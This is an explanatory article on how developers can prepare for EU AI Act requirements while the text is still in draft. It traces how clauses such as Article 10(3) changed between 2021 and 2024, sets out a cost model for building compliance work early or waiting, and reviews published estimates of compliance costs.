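# Implementing draft AI rules: what is wasted and what carries over when the text changes

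## How AI rules are drafted and when a text becomes binding

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed it on 21 April 2021, and the final text appeared more than three years later. Article 10 of the proposal required the data sets used to train and test sensitive systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". A company selling software for sorting job applications might have followed this clause literally in 2022, paying people to recheck every label, discarding every incomplete record and adopting a policy that promised customers error-free data. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", and for hiring software even this duty doesn't start until 2 December 2027. The company's checks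 would still be useful, but its zero-error policy was written for a requirement that never became law.

How should a developer read a draft rule and decide what to build before the text is final? When the text changes, which work is wasted and which carries over, meaning it stays usable with little or no rework?

### The layers of a rule

A developer who wants to know what the EU requires usually has to read several documents. The first is the law, which the European Parliament and the Council, representing the governments of the member states, adopt together. A regulation such as the AI Act binds companies directly in every member state, but its wording is general, so nobody can tell from the phrase "sufficiently representative", for example, how many job applicants over sixty a training set needs.

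Harmonised standards are meant to supply that detail. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them in expert committees at the Commission's request. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal cites it, a developer who follows it gets a presumption of conformity. This means the authorities assume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

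For general-purpose models, such as large language models, the Code of Practice of July 2025 fills the same gap. Independent experts drafted it in a process organised by the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, and model developers and civil society groups commented on the drafts. The Code carries less legal weight than a standard. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but adds that only standards bring the presumption of conformity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, confirms this in its recitals, the numbered explanations at the head of an EU law. Providers may still rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate.

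The Commission also issues guidelines on how it interprets the law. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines on the definition of an AI system are not legally binding and will be updated as necessary. Ignoring them would still be unwise, because Article 99 of the Act requires member states to take the Commission's guidelines into account in their penalty rules.

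The detailed layers come last, partly by design. A committee that has to turn "sufficiently representative" into a test method needs to know that the final law will use those words. The Act itself gives the Commission the task of issuing guidelines, so formal work on them cannot start before the Act exists. Expert committees also work by consensus, which is slow. The Commission tried to gain time by requesting the high-risk standards in May 2023, a year before the law was final, but CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines and the first standard came out only in October 2026. A company preparing a hiring tool in 2025 therefore had a final law but almost none of the detailed layers beneath it, and in practice was still working from drafts.

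### From proposal to date of application

Most EU laws pass through the ordinary legislative procedure, which begins with a proposal from the Commission. The proposal binds nobody. Parliament and the Council can amend any part of it, and it becomes law only if they agree on a text. They can also add rules on subjects the proposal didn't cover. According to European Parliament Research, the 2021 proposal for the AI Act already sorted AI systems by risk, and the final Act kept that approach, but Parliament and the Council later added the chapter on general-purpose models. A developer of language models who studied only the proposal would have missed the part of the Act that now matters most to them.

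In the Council, a working party of national experts handles the technical points and the member states' ambassadors handle the political ones. This redrafting of the AI Act was under way within months. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) is a compromise text that the Council's presidency sent to the delegations on 29 November 2021. In December 2022 the governments agreed a "general approach", all of which remained open to negotiation. According to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, a general approach shows Parliament where the Council's discussions are heading but does not replace the Council's formal position.

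Parliament works through a lead committee, where one member, the rapporteur, drafts the report. The full Parliament then votes. In June 2023 it adopted its amendments to the AI Act as a basis for negotiation. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Preparing for the EU AI Act*, advised companies to prepare using the amended wording of the data clause, which is not in the final law either.

Representatives of Parliament, the Council and the Commission then look for a compromise in informal meetings called trilogues. The final wording of a disputed clause can come from Parliament's version or the Council's, or be new, so this is a poor time to build anything that depends on exact wording. A deal reached in a trilogue has no legal force of its own. According to the notice carried in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, Parliament and the Council still had to formally adopt the agreement that negotiators reached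 on the 2026 amendment. The substance rarely changes after a deal, though. The Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note for the ambassadors on the same amendment, describes Parliament's vote as reflecting the compromise and therefore acceptable to the Council. Lawyers still refine the wording at this stage and may renumber articles.

"Parliament's position" can mean either the amendments Parliament brings to the trilogue or the formal first-reading position it adopts after the deal. For the AI Act, the two came nine months apart, and their texts differ considerably.

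After the formal votes, the presidents of both institutions sign the act and the Official Journal publishes it. From then on, only another legal act can change the wording. The act becomes part of EU law when it enters into force, which for the AI Act was the twentieth day after publication. Companies need not comply with a given article until its date of application, and Article 113 of the Act sets several such dates. Until then, compliance is voluntary, and the Commission encourages it through a scheme called the AI Pact. Springlex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application*, which reproduces the 2024 version, also includes a recital that encourages providers of high-risk systems to start early.

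Lawmakers can also use the gap to change the law. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponing them entered into force on 27 July, six days earlier. A company that stopped preparing when it heard of the provisional deal turned out to be right, but the original date was legally binding until the amendment entered into force.

What a company faces also depends on when enforcement starts and when its product first went on sale. Duties for new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could impose penalties only from 2 August 2026 (Stieffatre, *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply. A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start to apply must meet them only if its design later changes significantly.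 Under the 2026 amendment, one unit lawfully sold before that date is enough to extend this exemption to later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The text can still change after it applies. The European Commission says it can adapt parts of the Act itself, including the list of high-risk uses, which it must review every year. Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object to a change.

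How long an EU law will take is hard to predict. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *The EU law-making process* (2024) gives an average of 13 months for laws agreed at first reading between July 2019 and December 2022. The AI Act, also a first-reading agreement, took almost 39 months from proposal to publication, while its amendment took eight.

### The AI Act from April 2021 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
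|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| December 2022 | The Council agrees its general approach |
| May 2023 | The Commission requests harmonised standards for high-risk systems; the first comes out in October 2026 |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its amendments for the negotiation |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a provisional agreement |
| March and May 2024 | Parliament, then the Council, formally approve the text |
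| 12 July 2024 | The Official Journal publishes the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The general provisions and the first bans apply |
| 10 July 2025 | The final Code of Practice for general-purpose models appears |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models apply |
| 24 July 2026 | The Official Journal publishes the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones the high-risk requirements |
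| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general date of application; the Commission can now fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material applies; the extra time for older generative systems to mark their output ends |

The high-risk requirements follow on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Official Journal is the better source for a table of such dates, because even careful secondary sources can be wrong. European Parliament Research, for example, dates the adoption of the 2026 amendment to 29 May, while the published regulation records Parliament's vote on 16 June and the Council's on 29 June.

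### Who has to do what

A clause binds a company only if the company has the role that the clause names. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The company with the hiring software is a provider, and the employer who screens applicants with it is a deployer. If the software runs on a language model bought from a third company, that company is the model's provider and has separate duties.

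Some AI systems are high-risk because the Act lists their use in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, credit scoring and exam scoring as examples. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products that need an outside assessment, or are such products themselves. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must go through a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements.

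A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other products. Most such models carry only basic duties. Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Nobody can measure this risk directly, so the Act presumes it in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate other models. The extra duties include model evaluations and the reporting of serious incidents, according to the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, in the copy published by PPC Land (2025). The Commission has the power to change the threshold, and there is good reason to expect it to change, because it is a fixed number while the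 definition of systemic risk depends on what the most advanced models can do.

### Practice, evidence and mapping

When a company implements a rule, it produces up to three things, which go out of date at different rates. A safety practice is something the developer does to find or reduce harm. In the hiring company, two people independently label a sample of the applications and a third settles their disagreements. Evidence is the record that this happened, including the sample, the rate of disagreement, the date, the version of the data set and the name of the person who approved it. A compliance mapping is a table that links the practice and its evidence to a clause, here Article 10(3).

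Providers of high-risk systems have a legal duty to document their compliance. Under Article 11, in the version that the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set out for signature, the technical documentation must demonstrate that the system meets the requirements and must contain at least the items in an annex. A provider that checked its data well but kept no record would still be in breach. Some providers also keep complete records of checks that found nothing because nobody looked hard, and a mapping will not reveal this.

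Mappings take the least work of the three to make and are the first to become wrong when the text changes. Article 10(5) of the 2024 Act allowed providers of high-risk systems, under strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data such as ethnic origin to detect bias. The 2026 amendment deleted that paragraph and put the permission, with the same safeguards, into a new Article 4a that also covers deployers and other AI systems. A provider that already ran such bias tests lawfully could continue them and keep its old results, but every line of its mapping that pointed to Article 10(5) was wrong from 27 July 2026.

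A mapping can also be wrong from the start if it is based on a paraphrase. The European Commission's summary of Article 10, which carries a note that summaries have no legal force, describes the data sets as "free of errors" and omits the Act's qualification, "to the best extent possible". The aai-institute's *Data quality* guide, which links engineering practices to articles of the Act, omits it too. A team that copied either line into its mapping in 2026 would be using the requirement from the 2021 draft, so the entry should quote the clause itself and give the date of the version.

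## Sorting the clauses of a draft by how they are likely to change

The company that promised error-free data in 2022 read Article 10(3) as a single requirement that would either become law or fail. Most of the clause became law, but lawmakers changed how good the data had to be, and the company's promise depended on that part. A developer who splits a clause into parts can judge how likely each one is to change.

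### The six parts of a clause

A duty has six parts that can change independently: who is bound, what triggers the duty, what must be done, how well, with what evidence, and by when. The trigger is the fact that makes the duty apply, such as a system being high-risk. The standard for how well the work must be done is often expressed in a single adverb. Evidence covers the records, forms and notifications that show the work to an authority.

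Few clauses contain all six parts. Article 10(3) contains only what must be done and how well. The other parts are elsewhere in the Act, and an amendment there can change the duty without changing the wording of Article 10(3). For instance, if lawmakers took hiring off the list of high-risk uses, the company would no longer have a data-quality duty.

To compare two versions, a reader puts the parts side by side and asks whether each difference would change what a developer does. Many would not, such as the change from "user" in the proposal to "deployer" in the Act, which means much the same thing. A word-by-word comparison highlights such edits as strongly as the ones that matter.

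### Article 10(3) from 2021 to 2024

| Part | Proposal, 2021 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The provider (through Article 16) | The same |
| What triggers the duty | A high-risk system whose models learn from data | The same, plus the test data of high-risk systems that involve no training |
| What must be done | Use data that are relevant, representative, free of errors and complete, with suitable statistical properties | The same |
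| How well | No qualification | "Sufficiently" representative; free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible" and "in view of the intended purpose" |
| With what evidence | Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | The same, with a simplified form for small companies |
| By when | Before sale, from 24 months after the law enters into force | The same for hiring software, until the 2026 amendment |

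The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) required data sets to be free of errors, so a set of 10,000 job applications with one mistyped date would have failed. Less than nine months later, on 13 January 2022, the French presidency of the Council of the EU softened the standard by inserting "to the best extent possible". In the accompanying Council note, the presidency explained that data sets "can never be completely free of errors", an objection that companies piloting the clause also made. Negotiation could not change that fact, so a return to the absolute wording was unlikely, whatever Parliament wanted on other points.

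The presidency's explanation mentions only errors, but in the clause the qualifier comes before both "free of errors" and "complete", so it naturally reads as covering both. The general approach of December 2022 left the sentence unchanged.

The European Parliament's June 2023 version, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), also softened the standard, but did so by requiring data to be "appropriately vetted for errors". A provider could arguably meet this duty by keeping a record of careful checking, even if many errors remained. Under the Council's wording, an authority could still ask whether the provider might have removed more. Parliament also added "sufficiently" before "representative", tied completeness to the system's intended purpose and extended the clause to labels.

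By 25 September 2023 the negotiators had combined Parliament's and the Council's wording. A note of that date from the Council of the EU shows the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's versions beside a draft agreement. The agreed sentence has the Council's qualifier for errors and completeness, along with Parliament's "sufficiently representative" and its reference to the intended purpose, and no longer mentions labels. The note lists Parliament's version as the origin of the text, but the most important qualifier came from the Council, so the listing doesn't reliably show whose wording was adopted. The published Act differs from the draft agreement only in small edits, and the European Commission's marked-up text shows no change to the paragraph in 2026.

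The hiring company could have known about the change from December 2022, when the general approach was public. A small company may never have seen the January 2022 note, because the Council marked it LIMITE, a label for papers it does not release to the general public. From June 2023 neither the Council nor Parliament was asking for error-free data, so a zero-error policy no longer had any support in the negotiation.

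A developer could also prepare well from wording that later disappeared. Baker Botts, working from Parliament's version, advised setting clear protocols for collecting and preparing data and documenting the steps taken to ensure quality. That advice suits every version of the clause from 2021 to 2024, because it covers what must be done and what evidence is needed, and depends little on how well the work must be done.

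### Nine provisions in four texts

The table below extends the same comparison to nine provisions that largely determine whether the Act applies to a developer and how much work it requires. The Council column follows the general approach in the Council of the EU's paper of 25 November 2022, which ministers confirmed on 6 December. Article numbers are those of the final Act.

A part counts as moved if it differs in substance between the first text containing the provision and the final Act. Each change counts once, in the article where it was made. The count excludes the Act's shared start dates, which would otherwise appear in every row.

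| Provision | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 | Parts that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system, Art. 3(1) | "Software" built with a technique listed in an annex | A system with "elements of autonomy" that uses machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches | A "machine-based system" with "varying levels of autonomy" | Close to Parliament's wording, but the system also "infers" from its input how to generate outputs | Trigger |
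| High-risk classification, Art. 6(2)–(4) | Every system listed in Annex III | Listed systems, unless their output is "purely accessory" to a decision | Listed systems that pose a "significant risk" of harm | Listed systems, unless they pose no significant risk under one of four conditions; the provider must document and register an exemption | Trigger, evidence |
| Risk management, Art. 9(2)–(5) | "Known and foreseeable risks", including from misuse; users must learn of remaining risks | Risks "most likely to occur" to health, safety and fundamental rights | Also risks to democracy, the rule of law and the environment | "Reasonably foreseeable" risks to health, safety or fundamental rights; no separate duty to tell users of remaining risks | What must be done, how well |
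| Data quality, Art. 10(3) and (6) | "Free of errors and complete" | The same, "to the best extent possible" | "Appropriately vetted for errors" | The Council's qualifier with Parliament's "sufficiently representative" | Trigger, how well |
| Technical documentation, Art. 11(1) | Everything in Annex IV | Small companies may use equivalent documents unless the authority objects | Small companies may use equivalent documents if the authority approves | Small companies may use a simplified form from the Commission | Evidence |
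| Logging, Art. 12(1) | Automatic logs that conform to "recognised standards or common specifications" | The system must "technically allow" automatic logs | Logs that also conform to the "state of the art" | Close to the Council's wording | How well |
| Human oversight, Art. 14(4) | The overseer must "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations | Oversight "as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances" | The overseer must "sufficiently understand" them | The overseer must "properly understand" them, as appropriate and proportionate | How well |
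| Fundamental-rights impact assessment, Art. 27 | None | None | Nearly all deployers of listed high-risk systems, with consultation of affected groups | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers in credit scoring and life and health insurance; a standard template | Who, what must be done, evidence |
| General-purpose AI, Art. 53 and 55 | None | Adapted high-risk requirements for systems that others may use in high-risk ways | Separate duties for "foundation models" | Documentation and copyright duties for models; heavier duties for those with systemic risk | All six |

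The definition of AI shows why a trigger should have its own line. The annex to the proposal listed statistical methods and expert systems among the techniques that made software AI, so a spreadsheet that ranks applicants by a recruiter's own points formula might have qualified. GALA (2023), an alliance of advertising lawyers, reported that the Council narrowed the definition to separate AI from "more classical software systems", while Parliament aligned its version with that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The summary of the December 2023 deal in *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) also refers to the OECD's approach. The OECD had meanwhile revised its definition to stress that a system infers its outputs from its inputs. A developer who had correctly chosen the OECD's definition as a model in June 2023 therefore still had an outdated text by the end of the year.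 The recruiter's formula now falls outside the Act, because the recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people.

High-risk classification took longer to settle. In September 2023 the Council's presidency proposed a compromise in which listed systems would be high-risk by default, but a provider could assess its own system against three criteria, keep a record and register the result. According to the Council of the European Union, talks on 2 and 3 October "proved inconclusive". The final Article 6(3) has four conditions for exemption, such as performing a narrow procedural task or doing preparatory work for a human assessment. Any system that profiles people does not qualify for the exemption.

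How much this mattered depended on the product. Hiring was on the list in all four texts, and software that scores and ranks applicants was unlikely to qualify for any of the proposed exemptions, so its developer could plan on being covered. A company whose tool only converts CVs into a standard layout could not know whether it was covered until the final text, and it should have treated every high-risk duty as conditional.

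The impact assessment first appeared in Parliament's amendments. That version would have required a private employer that screens applicants to carry one out, but the final Act does not, unless the employer provides public services. Whether the assessment belonged in the employer's plan at all would have depended on who the duty covered.

The Council of the European Union and Parliament proposed rules for different kinds of general-purpose AI. The Council's comparison of the two positions describes its own Article 4b as covering general-purpose systems that may be used in high-risk ones, and Parliament's Article 28b as covering foundation models. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) quotes Parliament's definition, which begins with a model "trained on broad data at scale". The Council would have left the details to the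 Commission, which would have had up to 18 months after entry into force to adapt the high-risk requirements. The Council's text would also have exempted providers that in good faith excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions. A company that prepared by adding such an exclusion gained nothing, because the final duties apply to the model whatever its instructions exclude. The final text also did not keep Parliament's list of duties for foundation models in its proposed form.

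### What the count supports

| Part | Seven provisions already in the proposal | Two provisions added later |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | 0 | 2 |
| What triggers the duty | 3 | 1 |
| What must be done | 1 | 2 |
| How well | 4 | 1 |
| With what evidence | 2 | 2 |
| By when | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 9 |

In the seven older provisions, seven of the ten changes concerned the trigger or the standard. The person bound never changed, and the basic task changed once, when the duty to tell users about remaining risks was removed from Article 9. A provider that began managing risks, checking data, keeping logs and writing technical documentation in 2021 was doing the right kinds of work in 2024. It could not have known exactly how well it had to do that work or, in borderline cases, whether it had to do it at all.

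All four changes to the standard made it easier to meet. For example, "fully" became "properly", errors had to be removed only as far as possible, and logs no longer had to conform to a standard. The Council said its changes made the high-risk requirements "more technically feasible and less burdensome". An absolute word in a first draft is therefore a good candidate for change, especially if no developer could meet the requirement as written. The triggers changed less uniformly, since the definition and the classification rule became narrower but Article 10(6) extended the quality criteria to the test data of systems that involve no training.

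The two later provisions had no such stable core. Lawmakers wrote them during the negotiation, without the impact assessment and consultation that precede a Commission proposal, and were still deciding whom to regulate. It helps to record the version in which each clause first appeared, because a clause that is new in the latest draft has had less time to settle.

Dates are among the least reliable parts of a draft. The zero for dates in the older provisions comes from the counting rule and would mislead anyone who planned by it. The proposal gave companies 24 months after entry into force, the Council wanted 36, and the high-risk dates moved again even after the Act was final.

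One law supports only limited conclusions. The nine provisions are important, and important provisions attract more amendments than routine ones, so the count exaggerates how much of the Act changed. Another reader could also sort some changes differently. For example, the narrower set of risks in Article 9 is counted above as a change in how well something must be done, but it could equally be a change in what must be done. The negotiation was also unusual, since OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the date on the Council's final compromise text. The count is a reason to look at triggers and standards first, but it does not give the probability that a particular clause will change. Codes and technical standards may also change differently, because they do not pass through two legislative bodies.

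### Signals of stability

A large majority for a draft is weak evidence that its text will stay the same, because each vote shows agreement within one institution and the final text depends on agreement between two. The governments adopted the general approach unanimously, and Parliament passed its amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

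Looking for wording that the Council's and Parliament's positions share is more useful. Both left unchanged the rule that technical documentation must exist before a system goes on sale and stay up to date. They also kept the minimum logging requirements for remote biometric identification, such as recording the period of each use and the database searched. The final Act contains these rules almost word for word. Aims that both institutions shared also survived, even where their wording differed. Both softened the data standard, and both wanted to exempt systems that pose little risk from the high-risk list.

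Agreement on the means was less reliable. Both positions let small companies replace the Annex IV file with equivalent documents of their own, and differed only on the authority's role. By September 2023 the negotiators had replaced this option with a simplified form that the Commission would design. A small company that had relied on both positions to design its own format could keep the content but lost the legal basis for the format.

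Article 9(2)(b) of the proposal was a more seriously misleading case. It required providers to estimate and evaluate risks under conditions of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Council and Parliament both deleted it, and the September 2023 note marks the deletion as agreed, but the final Act restores it almost unchanged. A provider of hiring software that had stopped studying misuse, such as an employer using a tool built for warehouse jobs to rank nurses, would have had to start again. A closer reading would have prevented this by showing that Parliament had moved misuse into point (a) and that the Council still mentioned it in the rule on acceptable risk. Searching each version for the subject is safer than following a paragraph number.

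Existing product law would have supported the right prediction here. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 already required manufacturers to evaluate risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and Article 9 closely follows its risk-management rules. Precedent can also show which clauses are likely to be deleted. The proposal required logs to conform to recognised standards, but EU product law normally treats harmonised standards as voluntary. The French presidency deleted the requirement in January 2022 because standards "are not obligatory", and it was not restored. The requirement for error-free data and the duties for general-purpose models had no comparable precedent in product law, and both changed a great deal.

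Late in a negotiation, the drafters mark which text is still unsettled. In the September 2023 note, green rows have provisional agreement at technical level, and yellow rows await Parliament's final checks. Red rows and words in square brackets depend on political questions that the negotiators had postponed. In Articles 8 to 12, nine rows are red or contain such brackets. In eight of them, the negotiators dropped, shortened or replaced the marked words before the final Act. For example, they removed Parliament's references to democracy and the environment from the risk-management article. They also removed its proposal that systems log their energy consumption.

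The sentence in the ninth row allowed providers to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions. Its red mark and brackets signalled an unresolved dispute, but it survived with little more than a new cross-reference. A company that had cancelled planned field trials because of the marks would have been too cautious. Companies need a plan for both outcomes of an open passage, because the mark alone does not show which is more likely.

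Clauses in green rows could also change, and one was dropped even though every signal suggested it would stay. The proposal required providers to tell users about a system's remaining risks. The Council and Parliament both kept this duty, the Medical Devices Regulation has an equivalent, and the negotiators marked the row green, but the final Article 9 does not contain it. The hiring company would have wasted little work, because Article 13 still requires the instructions for use to describe foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks. The company could keep the warning it had written for recruiters and change only the line in its mapping.

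## Deciding what to build before the text is final

A developer who has sorted the clauses of a draft knows roughly which ones may change, but still has to decide whether to spend money implementing them now. A warning to recruiters costs so little that the developer can write it without much thought, but they should do a calculation before spending €400,000 on a test system.

### Comparing two costs

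Let C be the cost of the work and q the chance that the clause changes materially, meaning enough to change what the developer has to do. If it changes, a share s of the work carries over and the developer has to redo the rest. On average, building early therefore risks

q(1 − s)C.

Waiting costs money too. The deadline holds with probability h, and a developer who waited then has to rush, paying an extra amount R for contractors, overtime or a later launch. Waiting also means going without the protection and learning that the work would have brought in the meantime, worth V. The average cost of waiting is

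hR + V.

Both expressions leave out the ordinary cost of doing the work once, because the developer pays it either way. The table applies the comparison to three invented items, using illustrative numbers and h = 0.7 throughout.

| Item | C | q | s | R | V | Building early risks | Waiting risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing pipeline | €400,000 | 0.6 | 0.85 | €100,000 | €50,000 | €36,000 | €120,000 |
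| Dashboard for draft indicators | €100,000 | 0.6 | 0.1 | €10,000 | 0 | €54,000 | €7,000 |
| Conformity file | €150,000 | 0.5 | 0.4 | €60,000 | 0 | €45,000 | €42,000 |

An adversarial testing pipeline attacks the company's own system with hostile or misleading inputs to find failures. Most of the pipeline stays useful whatever the final clause requires, so the company should build it now. It should do so even if the deadline is certain to slip, because waiting would forgo €50,000 in protection and learning, which alone exceeds the €36,000 at risk. Waiting would be cheaper only if less than half of the pipeline carried over.

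The dashboard displays figures that providers would report under a draft, like the indicators in an early draft of the Code of Practice. If the final text omits them, almost none of the dashboard can be reused. The company should wait for the final text before building it, even if the deadline is certain to hold, because rushing the work costs only €10,000 extra.

The conformity file collects the documents that show a system meets the requirements. Waiting to prepare it risks €42,000, only €3,000 less than preparing it early. If h is 0.8, waiting risks €48,000 and preparing it early becomes the better choice. Nobody can estimate h well enough to rely on that difference, so the company should try to split the work. Suppose €70,000 of the cost is for describing the system and recording its tests, and 80% of that work would carry over. The other €80,000 is for forms and cross-references, and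 only 5% of that would carry over. If each part accounts for €30,000 of the rushing cost, waiting risks €21,000 for each. Starting early risks €7,000 for the descriptions and test records and €38,000 for the forms and cross-references. Doing the first part now and the second later therefore reduces the total risk to €28,000.

The inputs are guesses, but some can be estimated better than others. To estimate s, the developer can list the components of the work and check which would still be usable if the clause's trigger, standard or evidence changed. To estimate h, the developer can compare the time left before the deadline with the time an amendment takes. The 2026 amendment was fast and still took eight months, so a deadline three months away will almost certainly hold if no amendment is under negotiation. It then makes sense to try a high and a low value for each input and see whether the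 choice changes.

### What the comparison leaves out

Lawmakers sometimes drop a rule altogether. A developer who built early has then spent all of C and keeps only what is useful without the rule, while one who waited never has to do the work. A 10% chance of this would raise the early risk on the conformity file from €45,000 to €55,500, assuming the file has no other use. The same chance would bring the early risk on the pipeline to €72,400 even if the company scrapped all of it when the rule was dropped, which is still well below €120,000.

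If a clause changes shortly before the deadline and the deadline is not postponed, anyone who built early also has to rush. This adds another €12,600 to the risk of building the conformity file early, assuming that the cost of rushing is proportional to the amount of rework and that changes to the clause and to the deadline are independent.

The formula also treats the decision as a single choice between building now and waiting for the final text. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), a standard work of investment theory, explains why this can mislead. A firm that can't recover the money it invests, faces an uncertain future and is free to postpone holds something like a financial option. If it invests today, it gives up the chance to decide later with better information. The value of that chance is a cost of investing, so the firm should sometimes wait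 even if a project's expected benefits exceed its price.

The comparison already captures part of this option value, because a developer who waits for the final text avoids the loss q(1 − s)C, but it leaves out the dates between now and then. If a new draft due in three months will settle the clause on conformity files, and the company would still have time to work at a normal pace afterwards, waiting for that draft avoids nearly all of both the €45,000 and the €42,000. The useful date to calculate is therefore the last day the company can start without rushing. For a file that takes six months and a duty that starts on 2 December 2027, that is the beginning of June 2027. Until then, waiting costs only V.

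Waiting has little option value when the work mostly carries over, since the developer can recover most of the investment, or when the next draft is unlikely to settle anything. Sometimes doing the work supplies the missing information. For a few thousand euros, a trial run on one data set may show that a requirement is impossible to meet as written, which is a good reason to expect it to change.

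V is the hardest input to estimate in euros. Much of the benefit of a bias test goes to applicants whom the software would otherwise have wrongly rejected, and that benefit doesn't appear in the company's accounts. A company that counts only its own financial benefit will set V too low and wait too often.

### Published estimates of compliance costs

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) give the most detailed public estimate of C for the AI Act in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Commission ordered. They took a system that costs €170,000 to develop and listed the activities needed for each of five requirements. They used the German statistical office's cost model to assign each activity a number of minutes, and priced the time at €32 an hour. Labour came to €10,977 a year. Extra staff and outside data and services raised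 the total to €29,277, or 17% of the development cost.

That figure is for a company that does none of the work already. Renda and colleagues expected existing practice and experience to reduce it by about 36%, to €18,629, by 2025. They based this estimate on the assumption that the best-prepared industry, information technology, would avoid half the cost and that other industries would gradually catch up. Assuming also that 10% of AI systems are high-risk, they estimated the total EU cost at €347 million to €726 million in 2025. They excluded outside legal advice, and most of the experts at one of their workshops thought the rate of €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists.

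In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission used the same data but estimated a cost of only €6,000 to €7,000 per system. It left out robustness and accuracy (€10,733), because companies have to make sure their products work anyway, and human oversight (€7,764), because that cost falls mostly on users. It then cut the rest by about a third to account for what companies already do as normal business practice. Assuming that 5% to 15% of systems are high-risk, it estimated a total of €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification.

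The two figures per system differ by a factor of more than four, almost entirely because they use different definitions of what is extra. A developer estimating C also has to decide what is extra. If the hiring company would test its software's accuracy even without a law, that testing is not a cost of the rule, and a change in the rule cannot waste it.

The largest single cost, a quality management system, is included in neither figure. Providers of high-risk systems must have one, with documented procedures for design, testing and correction. Renda and colleagues estimated that a new system costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Mueller warned in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, that a small business could therefore pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, or about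 40% of its profits. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, made the same calculation for a company with a turnover of €10 million and a 10% margin.

CEPS, the research institute that led the study, objected. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that the €400,000 probably combines the top of the set-up range with a year's maintenance, and that only a company without any such system would pay it in full. On Voss's assumptions, maintenance alone would take about 7% of profits in later years. Commission staff went further, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), and said that counting the system at all would be "misleading" because most companies making AI already have one. Makers of medical devices or machinery, which other product laws already cover, plausibly do. A young company selling hiring software is much less likely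 to have one, so the critics' figure is closer to the truth for its first year.

The €31 billion in Mueller's title is harder to defend. CEPS says it comes from applying the 17% to all AI investment in the EU over five years, although the main requirements cover only high-risk systems and many companies already do part of the work. CEPS conceded that others could reasonably dispute the 10% share of high-risk systems, and Mueller said that the debate depends on that share.

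All these estimates started from a text that later changed. Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of the five requirements in the Commission's 2020 White Paper, a discussion document that came before the proposal. The Commission was still using the results in November 2025, when it proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that tying the start of these rules to the availability of standards would save businesses €68 million to €204 million a year. It raises the 2021 totals by 34%, the average increase that companies expected if they had to comply without harmonised standards.

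The 34% comes from a survey, with 44 responses, of companies that had pledged to apply parts of the Act early. A fifth of respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80%, another 13% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, and 27% expected 20% to 50%. The rest gave no figure. The average is 34% only if they are counted as expecting no increase, and about 57% if they are left out. The saving is also listed as recurring every year, although it can last only as long as the standards are missing.

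*The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (Jacques Delors Centre, 2026) criticises the Commission for counting savings but not costs. It points out that companies that had already adapted to the high-risk rules may have to pay again to adapt to the new ones. In the terms used above, the Commission estimated what the delay would save companies that had waited, but left out q(1 − s)C for companies that had already adapted.

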